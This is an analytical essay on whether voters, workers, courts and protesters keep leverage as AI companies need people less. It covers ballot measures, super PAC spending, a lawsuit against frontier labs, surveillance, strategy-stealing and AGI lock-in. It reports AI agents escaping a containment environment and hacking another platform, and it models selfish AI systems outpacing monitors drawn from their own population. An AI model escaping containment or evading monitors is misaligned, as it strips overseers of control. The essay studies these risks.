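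People could try to negotiate better terms now, while their work is still needed. But a side that expects to become stronger can't easily commit to keeping those terms, just as the European elites couldn't commit to paying the poor once the danger of revolution had passed. In Mohseni's model, people who expect a bad deal later prefer to halt AI development, even when both sides would gain from continuing. A binding promise from the stronger side would avoid this loss.

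### What the result depends on

Mohseni's main conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. A side that doesn't need, fear or care about people, and wants the same resources they do, has no reason to leave them anything. The claim that AI progress will lead to this situation is more doubtful.

Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need people less, lose less if bargaining fails, bargain harder and be able to harm people more. The first assumption could be wrong if new jobs for people keep appearing, or if people remain essential to making chips and maintaining power lines. The agents that have run real shops and cafés relied on people for the physical work. Robots would have to take over most of this work before θ came close to 1.

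The claim that people need almost perfect care also assumes that the stronger side always wants more. Without that assumption, people with no leverage still need some care, but much less.

Even if the stronger side cares about people, it might not last. In another part of the model, AI systems that keep more resources spread faster. If the caring systems leave people 20% of their resources, selfish ones spread unless they expect penalties of at least 20%. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is only 15%. Taking half of their resources would raise it to 25%, which is enough. But if the monitors came from the same population of AI systems, this would work only while fewer than a fifth of the systems were selfish. The same logic would apply to companies, as long as keeping more helped them grow.

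The basic model also measures only welfare, so the Americans in Hadshar's scenario would count as better off. Mohseni adds a version in which people also value the ability to correct the AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people come out ahead only if

α ≥ ρ × g / (ρ × g + c)

Here c is how much people value control, g is how much the AI values its current goal, and ρ is the chance that people would use full control to correct it. With c = 0.5 and g = 0.8, the required α rises from about 0.29 when ρ is 0.25 to 0.62 when ρ is 1. The more likely people are to overrule the AI, the more it has to care about them to accept their control. Presumably this also holds for human owners, who might pay for generous handouts but resist a regulator that could change what they do.

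### How much American employers still need people

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, which also includes profits and other earnings from production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers' share is below half. That share can fall even when pay rises, if profits grow faster.

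The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a higher figure, mainly because its measure covers a different part of the economy and counts some of what self-employed people earn. That figure is also a record low. But AI can't have started the decline. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

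The employment figures are mixed. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, and 59.3% of people aged 16 and over had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects official data. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million in a year. The economist Carl Weinberg took the figures as a sign of strength, since nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. We might expect larger raises if employers were competing for workers.

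None of these figures measures leverage directly. Workers' share of income can greatly understate their leverage. Employees receive about half of national income, but if they all stopped working, output would fall by far more than half, because most machines, offices and software still need people to run them. The share can also overstate leverage, because it includes the pay of chief executives and of millions of people whom employers could easily replace.

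A low unemployment rate is a little more informative, because strikers are harder to replace when few people are looking for work. But the rate counts everyone with a job equally, whether they maintain the power grid or do work that nobody would miss for a month.

Tax revenue is a better guide to how much the government depends on people. In 2024, the US federal government got about half of its revenue from individual income taxes, a third from payroll taxes, and a tenth from taxes on company profits. Some of the income tax came from rich people's investments, but most of the government's money depended on people having jobs.

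## Can voters, courts and protesters still stop AI companies?

In late 2026 voters and regulators could still block particular AI projects, but nobody had stopped the companies from developing more capable AI. On 3 November voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and eight days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Plaintiffs sued on 12 November to halt work on the most advanced models, but no judge has ruled on the case. All of this happened while AI companies still needed people as staff, builders, customers and taxpayers, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if they no longer did.

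| Contest | What opponents or regulators wanted | What they got | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre ballot measures | Bans, limits or a say over new projects | The result they wanted in 40 of 41 | 31 of the 40 results are binding, but only locally |
| Midterm elections | A Congress willing to regulate AI | Defeats for many candidates whom AI groups had backed | Winners can change their minds, and the president can veto a law |
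| Lawsuit of 12 November | A court order against developing or deploying new models | A filed case | Not at all unless a judge grants the order |
| Waymo in California | Cars that respect road closures and police | No driverless trips on freeways | Fully, until the state lifts the ban |

### Data centres on the ballot

AI companies need data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. Many residents worry about the electricity and water they use, the noise, and the land they take up, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the 40 results that went against data centres:

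| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, such as a ban on large data centres | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning, permission or negotiating terms for particular sites | 6 |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |

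The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Some limits are strict. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily.

These places don't represent the whole country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and questions like these are most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition in Ohio goes well beyond the towns that voted.

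The votes gave residents leverage that didn't depend on their labour, because a data centre needs land and a permit. But each town controls only its own land, and a company can usually build somewhere else. Towns that want the tax revenue may compete for the project, much as the technicians in the earlier example undercut each other. State governments could also override local bans.

Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. In Texas, James Talarico, who won his Senate race, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the exemption's projected cost is nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. But a US senator can't repeal a state tax break and a governor can't do it alone, so both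 would need the legislature's help.

### What AI money bought

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on a race as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

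Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's main AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future helped to defeat a critic but didn't get a supporter of light regulation in his place. Its campaign may still have frightened other politicians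 who were thinking of writing AI safety laws.

After that, the groups mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Where AI groups did enter close races, they usually lost. The table combines Sataua's figures with those in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

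| Race | AI group | What it spent | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | No |
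| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | No |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Yes |

The money became a campaign issue in South Carolina. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

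These defeats don't prove that voters were punishing AI companies, because Democrats had a very good year and most of the losers in the table were Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* shows that only 44% of all outside money in general elections backed winners. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races put 3% of its $345 million behind winners, while its Democratic counterpart backed only winners.

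A high win rate can also be misleading. Crypto companies, which fund similar groups, give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the largest crypto network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Money may have more influence in primaries, where fewer people vote and the candidates belong to the same party. White's *Election results* tracked crypto and AI money in primaries for 88 seats. About 72% of it went to the winning side, compared with 54% of all outside money in primaries. Part of the difference probably comes from backing favourites, and crypto groups spent much more than AI groups. Still, the difference gives some support to Hadshar's worry about who chooses the nominees, more than anything in the general election does.

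### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. The non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They object to practices including letting AI improve itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

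Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the companies' own statements. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but a warning about the future doesn't show that anyone has broken the law.

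The complaint also describes harm that has already happened. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to find out. That incident might persuade a judge to restrict how the company tests its agents, but an order to stop all frontier development would be a much bigger step.

To be entitled to sue under this law, private plaintiffs have also had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can qualify if it diverts staff time to fight the practice. A judge might still decide that a question this large belongs to the legislature. Law360's headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast" suggests that lawyers were already sceptical about suing before a disaster happens.

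If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind only the companies they sued. Chinese developers could carry on, and the defendants would appeal.

Courts have been better at making AI companies pay for past harm than at stopping them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but it continued to train new models.

Opponents of a slowdown can also use the courts. In September 2026, a group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they said could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption so they can slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging"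 (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That is, it suspected the companies wanted protection from competitors. Critch had suggested that antitrust law might stop boards from agreeing to keep control of their AI systems, and this dispute makes that more plausible.

### Why California could stop Waymo

California acted against Waymo much faster than a court would have. Several of the company's driverless cars had entered a freeway section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

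The ban was narrow, and Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company said nobody had been hurt, and its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that figure is right, the ban could cause a few injuries by putting people back into human-driven cars. The case shows that a regulator can stop an AI company, though its decision to do so may sometimes be wrong.

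California can suspend a company's driverless permits as well as restrict which roads its cars use. It suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the state accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

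California had this power because a company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars there, so officials didn't have to prove in court that the cars would cause a disaster. An American company can generally train and release a language model without a permit. Anyone who wants to stop it has to persuade a court or get a new law passed, and the company can keep working in the meantime. If an AI system ran a bank or a hospital, regulators could still threaten to revoke the organisation's licence.

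### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

In a poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both parties agreed that it was developing too fast. But Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, and President Donald Trump has mostly left the companies to regulate themselves.

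States have gone further. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one, which Bores co-wrote. Another California law requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a court to block that law and appealed when the court refused, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. Most people in the poll seem to want AI development to slow down, and none of these laws directly does that.

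Governments often fail to do what majorities want, so a 64% majority without a federal law is not unusual and may not mean that people have already lost their leverage. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

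Gilens and Page attributed much of this to the influence of rich people and business groups, which would itself be a reason to worry about AI wealth. Other researchers think they exaggerated that influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often.

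AI laws might also come slowly for ordinary reasons. Voters who say AI is moving "too fast" haven't said which law they want, and few people choose a candidate mainly because of AI. American law is hard to change because the House, the Senate and the president can each block a bill. This sometimes helps AI's critics, as it did in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

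Ordinary politics probably explains most of the gap. When voters decided a specific question by ballot, the industry nearly always lost, and politicians noticed. The next Congress will be a better test, since Democrats have won control and stress the need to regulate AI. A Trump veto of a popular bill would still be ordinary politics. It would look more like voters had lost leverage if candidates who promised strict rules abandoned those promises under industry pressure and voters could find nobody better to elect instead.

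Ordinary politics could still be too slow. The United States took decades to regulate tobacco seriously, and AI companies might become much harder to control in far less time.

### Protest and surveillance

People who can't get what they want through votes or courts can protest, but AI may help governments prevent protests from forming. The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared thousands of episodes of local unrest with records of almost three million government contracts. Officials bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

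Officials buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so it is hard to tell whether the technology then reduced protest. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which officials can't control and which affects how likely people are to protest. In places that had bought more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest, such as a day without rain, led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology, or the policing that came with it, discouraged people from protesting.

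*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years when they had unrest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) found that an earlier Chinese digital surveillance programme led local governments to arrest more activists and spend less on public goods. When officials know exactly who opposes them, they have less reason to keep everyone content, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, repression becomes easier than giving people money or the vote.

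People can still protest under heavy surveillance. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, despite widespread cameras. Police later tracked down some of the participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. It had other reasons to, including the spread of the virus and the damage to the economy, so the protests may only have hastened the decision.

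Protest movements have also become less successful around the world. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, examined campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win independence:

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average share of the population taking part at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% |
| 2010–2019 | Less than 34% | 1.3% |

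AI probably isn't the main reason nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often, because the decline began before facial recognition was common. Violent campaigns also did worse, with only 8% succeeding after 2010, so governments may have become better at surviving all kinds of challenges. Chenoweth thinks movements have come to rely too much on street demonstrations, which people can organise quickly online, and too little on strikes and other ways of refusing to cooperate. A strike that closes a port puts much more pressure on a government than a demonstration that ends the same evening.

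Mass protests can still bring down governments, as they did in Bangladesh in 2024 and in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025. In Madagascar, an army unit joined the protesters and its colonel then took power, which may not be the outcome most protesters wanted.

Most protesters against AI companies want something much smaller than a revolution, such as a cancelled data centre. Chenoweth's figures don't measure how often such protests succeed, but the explanation for the figures should still apply. A demonstration outside a company's office is more likely to work if staff, customers or officials are prepared to act on it.

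### Strikes against AI workers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. If obedient AI systems replaced the soldiers, officials and workers who can now refuse to help, strikes and civil disobedience would lose most of their effect.

In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and declared a government official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. Workers throughout Germany went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. If AI had done these jobs, the trains and power stations might have kept running, and a payment system that accepted his credentials would have paid his troops.

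Civil disobedience also works partly by overwhelming the authorities. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, so many young people were willing to go to jail for protesting against segregation that the city ran out of cells. A government with automatic surveillance might not need to jail protesters, because it could identify everyone in a crowd and take a fine from each person's bank account. Fining 100,000 people this way would be hardly more work than fining 100.

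A private company could use AI workers to outlast a strike without staging a coup or replacing every worker. If AI could keep the most profitable tenth of the business going for six months, most strikers would run out of savings before the six months were up.

Until robots do most physical work, a general strike would still do economic damage. AI systems might also refuse some orders, as people do, although their developers would decide which ones.

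The AI companies of 2026 are far less independent than this. They need electricians to build data centres, and researchers who could leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. None of the contests described here shows what happens when a company can ignore such threats.

### Cheap lawyers and researchers

AI also helps people who oppose companies and governments. A residents' group that can't afford a planning lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain a 600-page application, find its weak points and draft an objection. In 2025 a British service called Objector offered to do this with AI for £45. Journalists can use AI to search millions of leaked documents, and unions can use it to answer members' questions in many languages at any hour.

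Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 law students realistic legal tasks and found that AI tools raised their productivity on most of the tasks by about 34% to 140%. The gains might be larger for people who would otherwise have had no lawyer, provided they can spot mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

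Objections can also lose influence when they are easy to produce. When the US government proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake, according to New York's attorney general. Broadband companies had funded millions of the fake ones. If every planning office receives 10,000 well-written letters, officials will probably have AI summarise them, and a real resident's letter will count for less than it does now.

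AI can help organisers find sympathetic people and schedule a meeting, but building trust is harder to automate, and a strike works only if workers trust each other enough to risk their pay. Chenoweth's findings suggest that movements already have better tools for gathering a crowd than for keeping one together.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Whether AI helps challengers as much as it helps those in power depends partly on an idea from Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). If an AI with harmful goals has a good plan for gaining long-term influence, people with the same resources and equally capable AI that serves them should be able to copy the plan and gain just as much. Each side would then roughly keep the share of influence it started with.

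The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and an extra piece on the board never hurts. Christiano presents the assumption as a useful approximation, and much of his essay is about ways it could fail.

By the same reasoning, if a company uses AI to find favourable judges, persuade voters and search for embarrassing facts, its opponents, such as a union, could do so too. But under this assumption, people only keep their share of influence. A union with 1% of the computing power should expect about 1% of the influence, even if everything works perfectly.

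Some contests are even less favourable to the smaller side, while others are more favourable. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple formula for contests of this kind. If s is the challenger's share of the computing power used in a contest, then

chance of winning = s^r / (s^r + (1 − s)^r)

Here r measures how much extra computing power helps. These are the challenger's chances:

| How much extra computing helps | With 10% of the computing power | With 1% |
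|---|---|---|
| A little (r = 0.5) | 25% | 9% |
| In proportion (r = 1) | 10% | 1% |
| A lot (r = 2) | 1.2% | 0.01% |

A court case probably has a low r, because judges limit the length of briefs and give both sides time to speak. Once a residents' group has found the best argument, the company gains little from analysing the same law further. Votes are also limited, since each person has only one. The data centre measures fit this pattern, and so does the AI industry's poor record in close races, where spending more money soon stopped helping.

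Breaking into computer systems probably has a high r, because the side that finds a weakness first can use it before the other side repairs it. Financial trading probably has a high r too, and perhaps so does AI research. A company that wins in one of these areas can buy more computing power for the next contest, so its share would grow, whereas Christiano's assumption implies that it would stay constant.

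Challengers may also be unable to copy a strategy at all. Developers can keep their best models to themselves, or train the public versions to refuse certain requests, and a union might have to rent its AI from the company it is fighting. Models that anyone can download would help only if they are nearly as good and the union can pay to run them. Even with identical models, a company can replace its workers with AI, but the workers would also need its factories, customers and data centres to replace the company.

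## Could the arrangement become permanent?

People who lose a vote or a strike can usually try again. They would have far fewer chances if later majorities couldn't replace AI-run companies or the governments that depend on those companies' taxes. That could plausibly happen within a few decades. Making it permanent would take much more, probably including AI systems that never stop enforcing a fixed set of goals, which nobody yet knows how to build.

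| Kind of lock-in | What holds the arrangement in place | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Switching is expensive, and gets more so as more companies use the same system | A much better alternative, or somebody who can make everyone switch together |
| Political | The people who gain from the arrangement write the rules | A coalition strong enough to win under those rules |
| Enforced | AI systems carry out fixed goals and stop anyone from changing them | An outside power, or a fault in the systems |

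### Economic lock-in

A choice has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people make it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur explains this with an island that gets its first cars all at once, where nobody minds which side of the road to use. If slightly more drivers happen to keep left, keeping left becomes safer for everyone, and soon they all do it.

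His model works in a similar way. Imagine that companies choose, one after another, between two AI management systems, A and B. Half of the companies prefer A and half prefer B. In a version with numbers from Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a company gets 10 from the system it prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every company that already uses the system it picks. A company that prefers B will therefore choose A if

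8 + 0.1 × a > 10 + 0.1 × b

where a and b are the numbers of companies that already use A and B. This happens once A is more than 20 customers ahead. From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. If the companies arrive in random order, one system gets that far ahead after 441 customers on average, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

Small incentives won't reverse this. If A is 50 customers ahead, a company that prefers B still gains 3 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 1 for B would not change any company's choice. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift a market in this state.

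The market can also settle on the worse system. Suppose each company that chooses system A gains 10, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of A, while each company that chooses system B gains 4, plus 0.3 for every earlier user of B. The first company picks A, and so does every later one, because B still has no users. After 100 companies have chosen, their gains total 1,495, but they would have totaled 1,885, or 26% more, if all had chosen B.

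The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner could anticipate this and sell B below cost until enough companies had joined. The objection applies well to AI, because AI systems have owners, many of whom can afford years of losses. Chinese developers may already be doing something similar.

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they write that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses, with state help, while charging prices that American developers struggle to match. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because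 it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairs warn that removing Chinese AI models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

A single company could switch much faster. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once, but would need six months to replace one that it has built into a larger system.

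Finding all the models would be harder. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A government that wanted to remove Chinese models from the whole economy would have to trace the models behind many products like this one.

A company can probably leave its AI supplier within months, but it would usually move to another AI supplier. Returning to human managers could take much longer. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI might soon replace. If a country stopped training accountants, and each one normally worked for 40 years, about half would have retired after 20 years and hardly any of the rest would be under 40.

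Britain's railways show how long an expensive arrangement can last. Until the middle of the 20th century, they carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons. Puffert cites an estimate that larger, modern ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until they replaced a large proportion of them. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. A government could similarly make every company bring back human managers at the same time, but the companies would have a lot of influence over whether it wanted to.

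### Political lock-in

A party that wins an election may be able to redraw the districts for the next one, whereas a company doesn't usually get to rewrite competition law by winning customers from a rival. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008), the political scientist Paul Pierson gave this use of authority to gain more power as one of four reasons why politics tends to reinforce whatever already exists. The others are that people have to act together to change anything, that many institutions constrain them at once, and that politics is complicated and hard to see into. AI could make that last problem worse if it wrote laws that only another AI could understand.

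Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they become more likely to lose it over the others too. Imagine a bank that replaces half of its loan officers with AI:

1. The bank's wage bill falls and its profits rise.
2. It spends some of the extra profit on lobbyists and campaign donations, and some on advertisements that portray human loan officers as slow and biased.
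3. Voters become less attached to a rule that a person must approve every refusal of a loan, and the legislature drops it.
4. The bank replaces the remaining loan officers. Its profits rise again, so it has more to spend on getting rid of the next rule.

The former loan officers have less money for political causes and no longer pay union dues. They also pay less tax, so the government depends more on the bank's taxes.

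How far this goes depends on what influence is worth. Suppose the bank spends a share m of any extra profit on influence, and each dollar of influence brings in v dollars of further profit. Each dollar of extra profit then eventually becomes

1 + m × v + (m × v)² + … = 1 / (1 − m × v)

as long as m × v is below 1. If m is 2% and v is 10, a dollar becomes $1.25 and the process fades out. If v is 60, m × v is 1.2, and each round is bigger than the last until something else stops it.

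Nobody has a reliable general figure for v. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) found that companies that lobbied for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits saved about $220 for every dollar spent on lobbying, but that campaign was unusually successful. In *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued that companies would give politicians far more if donations reliably bought such large favours. Returns should also fall over time, because a company will usually pursue the most valuable and easiest changes first, and other companies may lobby against it.

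Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government or culture may not correct a bad economy, because harmful influence can spread between them as easily as good influence. They add that a remedy can move the problem somewhere else. For example, officials who regulate AI-made media to protect culture gain power over what people read and watch. Giving voters more direct control of the government also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate voters.

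The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence politicians and public attitudes, but it eventually lost much of that influence. In 1998, after leaked documents showed how much tobacco companies knew about the dangers of smoking, they agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over 25 years. The states had a financial reason to sue because they had paid for smokers' medical treatment. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have a financial reason to protect them instead.

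That isn't the situation in 2026. AI companies' political groups usually lost when they entered close races, and federal revenue still comes mostly from taxes on people. The loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe could become much stronger if either changed.

### Enforced lock-in

Even governments that never lose an election or a war change over time, because their leaders die and later officials reinterpret the rules. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work that people can, could remove these causes of change. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals exactly and to build institutions that would pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

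In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a country or company that dominates the world might make its constitution last. The ruling power could train an AGI to enforce the constitution and make all police and military robots obey that AGI. It could also store copies of the AGI in many places, in case of an attack or an accident. The working systems may change as they learn, so it would regularly reload the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's robots would do.

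Storage errors needn't be a serious obstacle. Suppose the AGI takes up 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. A single copy would pick up about 10 million errors each time. If the system kept three copies and took a majority vote on every bit, about 30 errors would get through. With five copies, about one error would get through in every 10,000 checks. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which wouldn't be true if a hacker changed them all.

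Leaders wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods, they would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If they had a 10% chance of losing power in each decade, they would have the same chance of lasting only a century.

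Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such lock-in is technically feasible, though that doesn't mean anyone will do it. MacAskill thinks somebody probably would try, because rulers have often purged opponents and held power as long as they could. He isn't confident that the necessary technology will arrive, but he thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will affect the very distant future.

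The plan also requires developers to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably even with current systems. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution from the beginning, its copies would preserve the mistake. Even a system that understood the constitution well would meet questions its makers had never considered, and it might give answers they would have hated. Holden Karnofsky takes long-term lock-in seriously but listed it among the weakest points of his argument about the importance of this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

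An AI-run company couldn't achieve this kind of permanence alone. Its software might pursue the same goal forever, but a court could dissolve the company and police could switch off its computers. To prevent that, it would need its own means of force, or a government unwilling or unable to act against it.

### What has undone entrenched power before

Death, defection, disaster, invention and rivalry have all brought down rulers or companies that seemed secure. AI staff and AI security forces would affect these threats very differently, because some of them worked only when the people in charge depended on other people.

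Francisco Franco ruled Spain for almost four decades and chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped dismantle the dictatorship, and Spain held free elections in 1977. An AI system could keep following a dead founder's instructions, so a company or government that it ran might never get a similar chance to change. At present, though, developers release new models every few months, and each replacement gives somebody a chance to change how a company operates. Human owners also still die. Succession would stop mattering only if those in power could live indefinitely or choose their successors' values exactly. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make both possible. He adds that a dictator who could design the whole population to be loyal wouldn't need to spy on it.

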